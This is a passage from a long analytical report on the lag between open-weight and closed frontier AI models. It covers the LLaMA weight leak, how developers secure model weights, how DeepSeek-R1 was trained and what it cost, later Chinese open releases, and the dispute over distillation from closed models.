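These dates assume that Meta would have published Llama 2 openly even without the leak. Meta had started training the model in January 2023, so it would have existed anyway, but whether Meta would still have opened it is harder to judge. In its July announcement, Meta (2023) cited its long history of giving away software and the more than 100,000 requests for access to the first LLaMA, and both reasons would have applied without a leak. But restricting access must have looked less worthwhile once the restriction had failed. If the leak changed Meta's decision, the public might otherwise have waited for Falcon 180B, a far larger model released in September, about six months after the leak.

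The leak probably gave the public a model of LLaMA's quality three to five months early, and perhaps six. The best single estimate for LLaMA 65B is four and a half months. Meta's restrictions could have kept the weights from the public for the 144 days between LLaMA's announcement and the release of Llama 2, but they did so for only seven days.

That estimate compares the leak with a scenario in which the weights stayed restricted. But if the torrent had not been posted on March 3, another person with access might well have posted one in April, and the actual leak would then have made the weights public only a few weeks sooner.

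### The reaction in Washington

Jeffrey Ladish, a cybersecurity researcher, responded to the leak by predicting "loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts". Kapoor and Narayanan replied to such warnings at the time that they knew of no documented cases of malicious use of language models. Clark worried less about LLaMA itself than about where the industry was heading. He thought Meta was using openness to stand out from its rivals, and called the result a "race to the bottom" in which companies moved from tight control of models to none.

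On June 6, 2023, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. They led the Senate subcommittee on technology and the law. In the letter, which Hawley's office published as *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023), they put "leak" in quotation marks and argued that Meta had checked applicants so lightly that it must have expected the model to spread. They also wrote that ChatGPT refused to write a message from someone pretending to be a son in trouble who needs money, while LLaMA wrote it.

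The senators accepted that open models help researchers find and fix weaknesses. Three months after the leak, their evidence of harm was thin. They cited automated profiles and conversations on the dating app Tinder, and the Alpaca demo, which was already offline. Their most useful questions were how many researchers Meta had approved and whether it had considered letting researchers use the model on Meta's servers instead of sending them the weights.

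Six weeks later Meta moved further towards openness by making Llama 2 free for research and commercial use. It argued that this was safer because many more people would look for faults. It also did some of what the senators had found missing. Before release, it had people try to provoke harmful answers and published the results, and it held back a 34-billion-parameter version that it had not had time to test enough. Meta's *Community-driven AI innovation comes alive with Llama 2* (2023) reports more than 150,000 download requests in the first week.

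### Later leaks

Around January 28, 2024, a user calling himself "Miqu Dev" uploaded an unfamiliar model with 70 billion weights to Hugging Face, and a link appeared on 4chan the same day. Early testers found the model surprisingly good, and it scored close to GPT-4 on one test. According to VentureBeat, Arthur Mensch, head of the French company Mistral, said an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access had leaked an old prototype, which Mistral had built by training Llama 2 further. Mensch didn't ask for its removal, but commented on the page that the uploader might consider giving credit.

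He had reason to be relaxed. In December 2023 Mistral had published the weights of Mixtral, a newer model than the leaked prototype, and claimed that it beat GPT-3.5 on most benchmarks, as Willison noted at the time. The Decoder reported that the prototype did as well as Mixtral or better in most early tests. The leak saved no time for anyone satisfied with Mixtral, and at most about eleven weeks for anyone who needed the prototype's better performance, since Meta published Llama 3 in April 2024.

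Nobody has publicly confirmed a leak or theft of a leading closed model's weights in 2025 or 2026, though several incidents were similar enough to cause confusion. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published about 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, its programming tool, through what OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026) describes as a packaging error. The code calls a model but cannot replace it. The "theft" in that title refers to Chinese firms collecting Claude's outputs through large numbers of accounts, which is distillation.

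In April, Anthropic was investigating unauthorized access to Claude Mythos Preview. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model* relays a Bloomberg report that members of a private online forum got in through a computer system meant for Anthropic's contractors. They could use the model, but only on Anthropic's servers, where the company could still cut off their access. In July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported a break-in to the company's own systems. Hugging Face stores private models for customers as well as public ones, so an intruder might find weights that their owners never meant to publish, but the leading closed developers keep their best models elsewhere.

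### Gated weights and secured weights

Meta and Anthropic both restricted their models to approved outsiders. Meta used gating, which means sending copies of the weights to approved people. Anthropic keeps the weights on servers it controls and lets partners send requests to the model, so its restriction depends on keeping the weights secure.

With gating, the risk grows with every copy. If each of n holders has an independent chance p of letting the weights out, the chance that at least one of them does is

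1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each holder independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking the weights, the chance of a leak is about 5 per cent with 50 holders, 63 per cent with 1,000, and nearly 100 per cent with 10,000. Meta did not say how many of the 100,000 requests it had granted, but a programme meant for universities around the world must have had many holders. Most of them risked little by leaking, since it would be hard to prove whose copy had been shared. Mistral's watermark, a hidden mark in its prototype, may have made the source of its leak easier to trace, but only after the file was public.

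Once model weights leak, access restrictions also hold back the wrong people. Chris Meserole, then at the Brookings Institution, told CyberScoop that LLaMA had ended up "in the worst place of all", still fairly closed to the general public but open to every malicious actor who looked for it. The licence still kept law-abiding companies from building products on LLaMA, but spammers could ignore it and use the model freely.

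The seven days LLaMA took to leak are therefore weak evidence about how long a developer can keep secured weights. The leaker did not have to break into Meta and needed only a copy that Meta had willingly sent out, or access to someone else's. OpenAI has kept GPT-3's weights on servers under its control since 2020, and no copy has appeared in public. The weights could still have been stolen without the public knowing, since a thief would probably have kept quiet.

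The formula for gated copies doesn't apply to secured weights either. It assumes that leaks come from careless or disloyal holders acting independently, whereas a serious thief picks a target and keeps trying. The risk of theft then depends mostly on the weights' value and the attacker's skill. On both counts, LLaMA was a poor guide to a model like Mythos Preview, which a foreign intelligence service would have had far more reason to steal.

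### What developers promise

On July 21, 2023, three days after the release of Llama 2, Meta and six other companies promised the White House that they would invest in protecting "proprietary and unreleased model weights" from outside attackers and their own staff. The promise did not specify how much protection was enough, which Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, tried to answer in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). They described 38 ways of getting at weights, including bribing employees and tampering with hardware, and set out five levels of security defined by the attacker each should stop. The first level should stop amateurs, the third should stop criminal gangs and disloyal insiders, and the fifth should stop the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. They thought no company could reach the fifth level without help from national security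 agencies. Among other things, they advised keeping fewer copies of the weights and letting fewer people touch them. Meta had done the opposite with LLaMA.

Developers have since adopted parts of this. Google DeepMind's safety framework, as revised in 2025, ties the most dangerous capability levels to RAND's security levels. Anthropic introduced a stricter security standard with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The standard requires two people to approve access to the weights and limits how fast data can leave the servers that hold them. Because the files are so large, the limit gives security staff time to notice a theft. At one megabyte per second, copying out a file the size of DeepSeek V4 Pro's, about 1.6 terabytes, would take more than 18 days. Since January 2026, California law has also required the largest developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights.

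Anthropic designed its 2025 security standard to stop criminal groups and most insiders, but not state-backed attackers who target the company specifically or the most sophisticated insiders. A developer with similar security can reasonably expect its weights to stay off the public internet until someone publishes an equally capable model. It has much less reason to expect to keep them from a determined intelligence service for that long.

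## DeepSeek-R1 and the open releases that followed

Even if a company guards its weights well, another company can work out the same technique and publish its own model. DeepSeek did this in January 2025 with R1, which anyone could download. R1 did about as well as OpenAI's o1 on hard mathematics, a little over four months after OpenAI first showed what such a model could do.

### What o1 introduced

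Until 2024, developers improved language models mainly by training bigger ones on more text and then training them to imitate good answers. On September 12, 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of its first reasoning model. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) describes the new method as large-scale reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, applied to the steps a model writes out before it answers. The model attempts a problem at length, and training makes it more likely to repeat whatever led to a good result.

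On the AIME, a hard mathematics exam for American high-school students, OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved about 10 per cent of the problems. o1-preview solved 45 per cent, and a stronger o1 that OpenAI had not yet released solved 74 per cent. Scores kept rising as OpenAI used more computing power for the trial-and-error training, and as it let the model think for longer about each question.

OpenAI published the model's scores but not its training method. It also hid the model's raw reasoning and showed users a summary, partly for competitive advantage and partly so that it could monitor the reasoning for signs of manipulation. Rivals knew that training by trial and error worked, and that more of it worked better, but they had to work out the method themselves.

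### How DeepSeek trained R1

In December 2024, DeepSeek published the weights of DeepSeek-V3, a strong ordinary model. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025) explains how the company turned V3 into a reasoning model. The first version of the paper came out with R1's weights, and *Nature* published a fuller, peer-reviewed version in September 2025.

DeepSeek started with an experiment called R1-Zero, using the base version of V3, which had only learned to predict text. It gave the model problems in mathematics, programming and logic whose answers a program could check, but did not show it how to reason. At each training step the model tried 32 problems, 16 times each. An attempt earned one reward for a correct answer and another for keeping its reasoning separate from the answer.

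The training method, group relative policy optimization, compares each attempt with the others at the same problem. The score that drives the learning is

A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

where r is the attempt's own reward. Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct and earn 1, while the other 12 earn 0 (leaving aside the reward for format). The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct attempt scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the steps in the correct attempts more likely and the others less likely, with limits on how far the model can change at once. An older method needs a second model of similar size to predict the rewards, so this one saves a lot of computing.

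A model that fails all 16 attempts learns nothing from the problem, because no attempt is better than the rest. V3's quality therefore mattered a great deal. According to Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1*, most of the difficulty in making this kind of training work is getting a good, cheap and fast base model.

Over 10,400 steps, R1-Zero's AIME score rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Its answers grew longer, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as common. But it mixed Chinese and English in its reasoning, was hard to read and did poorly on ordinary requests. To make a usable model, DeepSeek went back to the V3 base and trained it in four stages:

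1. It fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand worked examples. Many began as correct R1-Zero solutions, which people and V3 rewrote in a more natural style. The AIME score after this stage was 59 per cent.
2. It ran reinforcement learning again, with an extra reward for reasoning in one language. The score rose to 74.
3. It collected about 600,000 correct reasoning examples, mostly from the resulting model, added 200,000 examples of other work such as writing and translation, and fine-tuned the base model on all of them. The score was 78.
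4. It ran a last round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpful and harmless answers, as judged by separate models. The finished R1 scored 79.8.

The table compares R1 with two versions of o1 and with V3, the ordinary chat model built on the same base. The figures are percentages. The o1 scores are those OpenAI reported, because DeepSeek's researchers had trouble accessing o1 from mainland China.

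| Test | o1-preview (Sept 2024) | o1 (Dec 2024) | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 44.6 | 79.2 | 39.2 | 79.8 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 85.5 | 96.4 | 90.2 | 97.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 73.3 | 75.7 | 59.1 | 71.5 |

R1's lag is 4.3 months in the comparison of 17 benchmarks and 130 days on Raschka's index, which is the same interval because both pair R1 with o1-preview. This pairing overstates the lag in some subjects and understates it in others, because DeepSeek had caught up in the kind of reasoning that a program can check but not in knowledge. In mathematics, R1 was far ahead of o1-preview and level with the December version of o1, which was only five weeks old. On GPQA it was still slightly behind o1-preview, and on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, it scored 30 per cent against 47 for the December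 o1.

### What R1 cost

CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* is typical of headlines from September 2025. The figure is real, but it covers only the work done after the V3 base model was trained. Guo and colleagues count 147,000 chip hours at a rental price of $2 an hour, which comes to $202,000 for R1-Zero, $82,000 for R1 and $10,000 for creating the fine-tuning data. V3 took about 2.7 million chip hours, or more than $5 million at the same price, bringing the total to a little under $6 million.

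Even the $6 million figure covers only the runs that worked, and leaves out experiments, data collection and salaries. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek Debates* gives the example of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which cost tens of millions of dollars to train, and argues that Anthropic would not have needed to raise billions from Google and Amazon if that had been its total cost.

R1 was still cheap. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3* (Taboga, 2026) cites estimates of $79 million in computing for GPT-4 and $170 million for Llama 3.1 405B. Taboga adds that DeepSeek's cost figures were mostly self-reported and that some analysts doubted them. Epoch AI found no sign of underreporting. It attributed the low cost to a more efficient design and judged DeepSeek to be about six months behind the leading American companies in efficiency.

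Counting arithmetic operations avoids arguments about prices. Training takes about six operations per token for each weight in use. V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion weights at a time and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

Epoch AI estimates that training R1, including the reinforcement learning, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Its figure for o1 is ten times as large, 4 × 10²⁵, but it calls this a guess that assumes OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and used little compute for the later training. On those assumptions, the tenfold difference comes almost entirely from the base models, so it is very weak evidence of which company was better at teaching a model to reason.

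The $294,000 figure is misleading as the price of R1, but it helps show how fast a rival can copy a method. A company that knew the method and already had a model as good as V3 could add reasoning with about twelve days of computing on 512 chips. The method was public from January 20, and any company without its own base model could download V3.

### Why one release closed so much of the distance

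o1's advance came from a training stage that DeepSeek could add to a model it had already finished. If OpenAI had pulled ahead by training a much larger model, DeepSeek would have needed a similarly large run to follow. Other laboratories also produced reasoning models within months, according to Epoch AI, some with several times less computing than OpenAI. Epoch considers reasoning a far bigger gain in efficiency than most innovations, so early adopters improved their models greatly with little computing.

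Researchers at OpenAI reportedly suspected that DeepSeek had also trained R1 on outputs from OpenAI's models, which DeepSeek denies. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, who reviewed the *Nature* paper, told Scientific American (*Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*) that he could not rule this out, but that other laboratories' attempts to repeat the work suggested the recipe was good enough without OpenAI's outputs.

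DeepSeek released R1 under a licence that allows almost any use, and people had downloaded the model 10.9 million times by September 2025. Huan Sun of Ohio State University told Scientific American that almost all work that year on reinforcement learning in language models might owe something to R1. DeepSeek also used R1's answers to train small models that others had published. One with 7 billion weights, small enough for a laptop, scored 55.5 per cent on the AIME, above o1-preview, but only 49 per cent on GPQA. People with ordinary computers usually wait most of a year for frontier performance, but in competition maths they waited no longer than anyone else.

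Publishing the training method also helped closed developers. Epoch AI points out that companies with far more computing power read the open literature and can copy it. OpenAI had already reported that o1 improved with more reinforcement learning, so the companies with the most chips could probably push the shared method furthest. An open release of this kind can therefore shorten the lag sharply, but the effect may not last.

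### The lag since R1

The comparison of 17 benchmarks, in which the lag was smallest around R1's release and has grown since, fits that account. Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, saw the lag neither growing nor shrinking. He put it at about six months in February 2026 and thought it would most likely be six to nine months in the future. He was surprised that it was not widening, given how much more the American companies could spend. He thinks much of the catching up probably comes from open developers constantly distilling the best closed models, though distillation seems less relevant to him now that developers rely more on reinforcement learning. He also thinks a discovery that could put open models ahead is most likely to come from China, because laboratories there build openly on one another's innovations.

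The main opposing view comes from Cloutier and colleagues, who found that the lag halved with each era. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) shows how one model can support either view, depending on the index. scaling01 measured Kimi K3 on two indexes just after Moonshot announced the model in July 2026. On Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, it was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind the American frontier, and the trend lines showed Chinese models overtaking American ones in late 2027. On Epoch AI's index, using a preliminary score, it was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind, and the trend lines never crossed.

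The indexes disagree because they weight skills differently. Agent tasks and short programming problems make up 58 per cent of the Intelligence Index. Developers can see those tests and a program can check the answers, so they suit reinforcement learning. Epoch's index adjusts for the difficulty of each test. On FrontierMath, which consists of very hard and mostly secret mathematics problems, Kimi K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older. In September 2026, Epoch AI found a lag of about seven months on a test of working out from photographs how to assemble IKEA furniture, a skill that few developers train for.

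The lag may well be shrinking for work that resembles popular tests, but the evidence that it is shrinking more generally is weak. scaling01 mistrusts the Intelligence Index as a measure of general ability, though readers who care mainly about everyday programming may reasonably prefer the index.

### From Kimi K3 to Amazon Ergo

Taboga reports that Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax released open-weight models in 2025. R1's successors were much bigger. Prothom Alo's *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model* reports that the largest Chinese models in the first half of 2026, DeepSeek V4 Pro and LongCat-2.0 from the delivery company Meituan, each had 1.6 trillion weights. Kimi K3 had 2.8 trillion.

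R1 was a cheap imitation, at $2.19 per million output tokens against $60 for o1-preview. Moonshot charged $15 for Kimi K3, half the price of GPT-5.6 Sol, but Kimi K3 used many more tokens than most models. According to Taboga, running every test in the Intelligence Index cost $2,437 with Kimi K3 and $3,443 with GPT-5.6 Sol, which was twice as fast. Releasing the weights of a model this large no longer makes its capability almost free on release day.

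A developer's choice of tests affects how large the lag appears, as Moonshot's results show. Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 tests that Moonshot published, and beat Claude Fable 5 on 12. scaling01 notes that 24 of the 35 covered vision or agent tasks, and that the list had no cyber or biology tests and little serious mathematics.

The lag also depends on which models closed companies have released. scaling01 suspects that Kimi K3 looked close to closed models partly because OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back stronger ones over legal uncertainty. A few days after Kimi K3's release, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which overtook it on the Intelligence Index. Taboga mentions speculation that American companies keep finished models in reserve for such moments, but says no public evidence confirms it.

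Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights in late July, along with a technical report and some of the software it uses to run the model, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 followed in August with stronger hacking abilities. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users into working attacks. It did so for six releases, at about $1,000 each.

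Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on November 4 and Amazon Ergo on December 1, allowing a rough check of an earlier forecast. In July, scaling01 estimated that Moonshot would reach the general ability of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's restricted model from April, in late December, 8.6 months after Mythos Preview was announced. The estimate put Mythos Preview one point above Claude Fable 5 on Epoch's index. By Raschka's measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro equalled Claude Fable 5.1, which scored higher than Fable 5. If the two indexes give similar results, an open-weight model reached Mythos Preview's level in about seven months. They may not, since Epoch's index has tended to show longer lags.

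### Who chooses to publish

Each of these dates depended on a company choosing to release a model it could have kept private, and companies have changed their minds in both directions. In July 2024, when Meta's Llama models were the leading open models, Mark Zuckerberg published an essay titled "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward". According to Epoch AI, Meta later reportedly discussed dropping its largest Llama 4 model in favour of a closed one, and then planned to keep its next models closed initially. Alibaba, whose Qwen models many researchers build on, has also shown signs of moving towards closed releases.

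DeepSeek's example encouraged other companies to publish weights. Baidu had been committed to closed models, but it published the weights of ERNIE 4.5 and cited DeepSeek as a reason. OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Google and Nvidia also publish open models, and Nvidia releases training data and recipes for some of its models. However, the American companies that sell closed models publish weaker models than the ones they sell, which does little to shorten the lag between open models and the frontier.

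Business incentives explain much of this. A company that earns money from cloud services, or from the tools around a model, loses little by giving the weights away, and a company short of chips may gain from it. Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after launching Kimi K3 because it could not serve them all. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* notes that publishing the weights would let other organisations run the model instead. Competition adds to the pressure to publish. Shares in Z.ai fell 35 per cent around the launch of Kimi K3 and those in MiniMax fell 17 per cent, although other news was moving the market that week. Lambert writes that only the most successful open models attract many users, so a laboratory whose open model falls behind has a strong reason to publish a better one.

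Open models' short lag is less fragile than when it depended on Meta, because more companies could now publish weights. Open models kept up after Meta's retreat because DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai took its place. But all three are Chinese, and Epoch AI lists government strategy among the factors that decide which laboratories stay open. Raschka's figures give a rough idea of what could happen if Beijing changed its policy. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the closed frontier, while the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Without the Chinese releases, the lag that day would have been nearly twice as long, and perhaps longer, since American developers also learn from the models that Chinese companies publish.

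## Distillation from closed models

Distillation trains a model, called the student, on the answers of a stronger model, called the teacher. It doesn't require the teacher's weights, and every customer of a closed model receives its answers. Stanford's Alpaca was an early, harmless example. By 2026 governments were in dispute over the practice.

### How answers pass on ability

At each step a language model gives every possible next token a probability. In the original method, which Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues described in 2015, the student learns to match all of the teacher's probabilities. Training adjusts it to reduce

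−Σ p(i) log q(i)

where p(i) is the teacher's probability for token i, q(i) is the student's, and the sum runs over every token the models know. Companies that sell access generally keep p private. Customers see only the token that the model picked, so they train the student to reduce −log q(picked token) instead. If the teacher gives "stir" 70 per cent and "shake" 30, the original method shows the student both numbers at once. A customer gets one word and would have to ask many times to work out the proportions. Averaged over many answers the two formulas agree, so the customer's version works but needs more text. Lambert, in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, thinks "synthetic data" is a better name for it, and calls it arguably the most useful method researchers have for improving models from day to day.

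Distillation is useful because finding a good solution to a hard problem takes far more computing than learning from one. The saving is largest where trial and error would otherwise stall. R1-Zero, for example, learned nothing from a problem if all 16 of its attempts failed. A model that solves some kind of problem once in a thousand tries will fail all 16 about 98 per cent of the time. If training on another model's solutions raises its success rate to one in ten, that figure falls to 19 per cent, and the model can then improve by trial and error.

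AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, describes a typical case. In November 2024, two months after OpenAI released o1-preview, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from o1, translating them with a cheaper OpenAI model and building 10,750 training examples in two languages. They used these to improve a Qwen model from Alibaba. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation is attractive because developers can reuse the result of one expensive query. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

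Distillation is common and not in itself illegal. Companies distil their own large models into cheaper ones for sale, and academics in many countries train on the outputs of commercial models. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competitors, but they do so through contract terms. In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, Lambert objects to the phrase "distillation attack" because it confuses a standard technique with the abuse of a service, though he does want American companies to stop others from abusing their services.

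### Accusations and replies

OpenAI had suspected DeepSeek of distilling its models since the release of R1. In February 2026, OpenAI told the US House committee on China that DeepSeek employees had got around its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' outputs, according to Just Security, an online journal on law and security policy.

The same month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies would have broken its regional restrictions as well as its terms of service. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, mostly about programming and using software tools. Moonshot made over 3.4 million, on similar subjects and on computer vision. DeepSeek, the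 best known of the three, made about 150,000, less than 1% of the total. In some of these, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria, so that the grades could serve as rewards in training.

Anthropic attributed the accounts mainly by using technical records of the requests, which in Moonshot's case matched the public profiles of senior staff. It published counts and described this method but did not release the records, so outsiders have to take the attribution largely on trust. Anthropic released a new Claude model while it was still watching MiniMax's campaign, and within 24 hours MiniMax had moved nearly half its traffic to the new model.

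In April the White House joined in the accusations. Michael Kratsios, who runs its science and technology office, argued that companies relying on distillation might not keep their abilities as detection improved (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). After Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July, Kratsios alleged that the company had drawn on Anthropic's Claude Fable and had built an internal platform for distilling American models. Randy Xia of Moonshot replied sarcastically that, since Fable came out on July 1 and Kimi K3 on July 15, his company must have set a world record by researching, distilling, training and releasing a frontier model in 15 days (Wallstreetcn, *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*).

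Xia's joke depends on his dates. According to Raschka, Fable 5 first went on sale around June 9, five weeks before Kimi K3. Xia may have been counting from its return after a temporary American restriction. Five weeks is far too short to train a model of Kimi K3's size from scratch, though a developer could add examples taken from another model to the last stages of training in that time. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reports that some researchers pointed to the lack of evidence and credited Moonshot's own technical innovations.

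On September 8 three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, made a much broader accusation. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), they allege that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. They also allege that distillation is "the core—not merely a supplement" of how these companies develop AI, and state that Moonshot used significant amounts of Fable 5 data for Kimi K3.

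The advisory details which models each company used, but gives no figures for the agencies' claim that distillation makes development significantly quicker and cheaper. It also lists a dozen American models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, and some of them don't fit those dates. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in August and September 2025, long after R1's weights became public in January, so they could only have helped later versions. The list omits OpenAI's o1, the model DeepSeek built R1 to match. The companies may well have distilled on the scale alleged, but the advisory is poor evidence that distillation explains R1's success.

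China's foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded and a smear. Its spokesperson, Mao Ning, attributed the country's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength", as ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) reports. Chinese regulators had been less dismissive in private talks in Chengdu in July. According to a US official interviewed by Reuters, they defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against real theft of intellectual property, but made no commitments. Reuters also found that Beijing encourages distillation in general, to make AI cheap enough for factories.

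The same US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both sides have reasons to slant their accounts. The case for restricting chips looks stronger if Chinese progress depends on American models. Anthropic, which supports chip controls, makes that argument. People close to the Chinese companies would naturally prefer to credit their engineers.

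### What a distilled model keeps

In an April 2026 analysis for Epoch AI, Anson Ho asks whether distillation could make up for a tenfold shortage of computing power, which is roughly what many Chinese and open developers face. He starts with the small models that DeepSeek made by training Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on R1's output. The table compares them with R1, with sizes in billions of weights in use at any one step and scores as percentages.

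| Model | Size | AIME (competition mathematics) | MATH (easier competition mathematics) | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| R1 distilled into Qwen, large | 32 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| R1 distilled into Qwen, medium | 14 | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| R1 distilled into Qwen, small | 7 | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| R1 distilled into Qwen, smallest | 1.5 | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

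The largest student model keeps most of R1's mathematical ability but scores nine points lower on GPQA. The smallest still solves five in six of the easier mathematics problems, but its GPQA score is not far above the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options. Distillation seems to pass on problem-solving methods fairly well, but a small model has little room for specialist knowledge.

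Distillation appears to greatly reduce the computing needed to reach a given test score. Ho estimates that the distilled models needed several times less pretraining compute than ordinary models would have needed to reach the same GPQA scores, and at least hundreds of times less for MATH. He distrusts figures that differ so much between two tests, so he looks for cases that cover a wider range of abilities. Olmo 3, an American open model whose training included distillation, beat the best open models of its size while using a sixth as much text. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer weights than the models that taught them, and in blind comparisons people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 per cent of the time.

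From this patchy evidence, Ho tentatively guesses that distillation can cut the compute a developer needs several-fold across a broad set of abilities, but he doubts that it makes up for the full tenfold shortage. The saving can be much larger for a developer that wants only one narrow skill, which matters here because someone planning misuse may want only that.

Distillation requires a modest amount of text. DeepSeek's small models were trained on about 800,000 examples of roughly 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion tokens. Ho estimates that MiniMax's alleged distillation of Claude used around 100 billion. At the $30 per million tokens OpenAI charged for GPT-5.6 Sol's output, 100 billion tokens would cost $3 million. The two cases may not be fully comparable, since Ho notes that DeepSeek had access to R1's full probabilities. But DeepSeek's paper describes ordinary training on written examples.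 If the paper is right, a paying customer could have done the same, provided the seller showed its model's reasoning, as DeepSeek does and OpenAI does not.

Ho gives four caveats. Distillation works less well the smaller the student is, and he would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller kept all its teacher's abilities. Distilled models are more likely to do well on popular benchmarks than in general, and OpenAI's mini models often do worse on tests of factual recall. Frontier companies could reserve their strongest models for themselves or selected customers, which would leave rivals without a good teacher. Learning to reason across many kinds of task usually takes large-scale trial and error by the student itself, so a developer still has to build the systems for that training and pay to run them.

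### Why Lambert thinks it explains less

Lambert develops the last of those caveats furthest. He helps build Olmo 3, so he has direct experience of the work and a stake in open models' reputation. In February he accepted that MiniMax and Moonshot's exchanges could noticeably improve a model. At 10,000 to 25,000 tokens each, the exchanges total between 150 and 400 billion tokens, against 20 billion in the comparable part of Olmo 3's training data. He considered DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible, and he still did not think distillation was a crucial factor in the Chinese laboratories' capabilities.

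Lambert's later essay *How distillation is used today*, written after Kimi K3, explains where in the process distillation helps. A developer starts with perhaps a million problems and high-quality solutions and trains the model to imitate them. A strong teacher model is most valuable at that stage, particularly in a field where the developer has nothing of its own. Lambert gives the example of CritPt, a physics benchmark on which American models are far ahead. A long process of filtering, further examples and reinforcement learning follows, and it produces a growing share of the final performance.

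A teacher's text cannot replace the later reinforcement learning, in which the student learns from its own attempts. The student has to generate those attempts itself, and that accounts for most of the cost. A stronger model could grade them, as DeepSeek allegedly had Claude do, but Lambert thinks the gain would be small and that Fable would be too expensive to use as a grader.

The strongest teacher is often not the best one. Lambert reports that open projects have struggled to improve their training data by switching to stronger teachers, and that outputs from some teachers have unexpectedly made students worse. As open-weight models improve, developers can also distill from them and rely less on Claude or GPT. For these reasons he believes distillation is "becoming less impactful". He doubts that Fable 5 contributed anything to Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2, given the dates, and Interconnects' *Kimi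 K3* says all American closed models together contributed to Kimi K3 to "a relatively small degree" at most. His view on Fable contradicts that of the security agencies, and neither side has published evidence that would settle the disagreement.

In another February essay he rated distillation higher, and thought it probably explained much of how open models kept up. The two views are compatible if distillation mainly helps a laboratory get started on each new skill and its own training develops the skill from there, which seems to be roughly how DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai work.

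Distillation by itself can bring a student model close to its teacher, and with enough further training the student can pass it. Officials have argued that it never can. The White House wrote in April that distilled models "do not replicate the full performance of the original", and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that the Chinese "can never get ahead of us". Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that the White House's claim had been true a few months earlier but no longer held consistently, citing the cybersecurity skills of Z.ai's GLM-5.1. Lambert points out that Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was for a time better than the larger Claude Opus, partly because Anthropic had distilled Opus into it so well.

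### From computing to months

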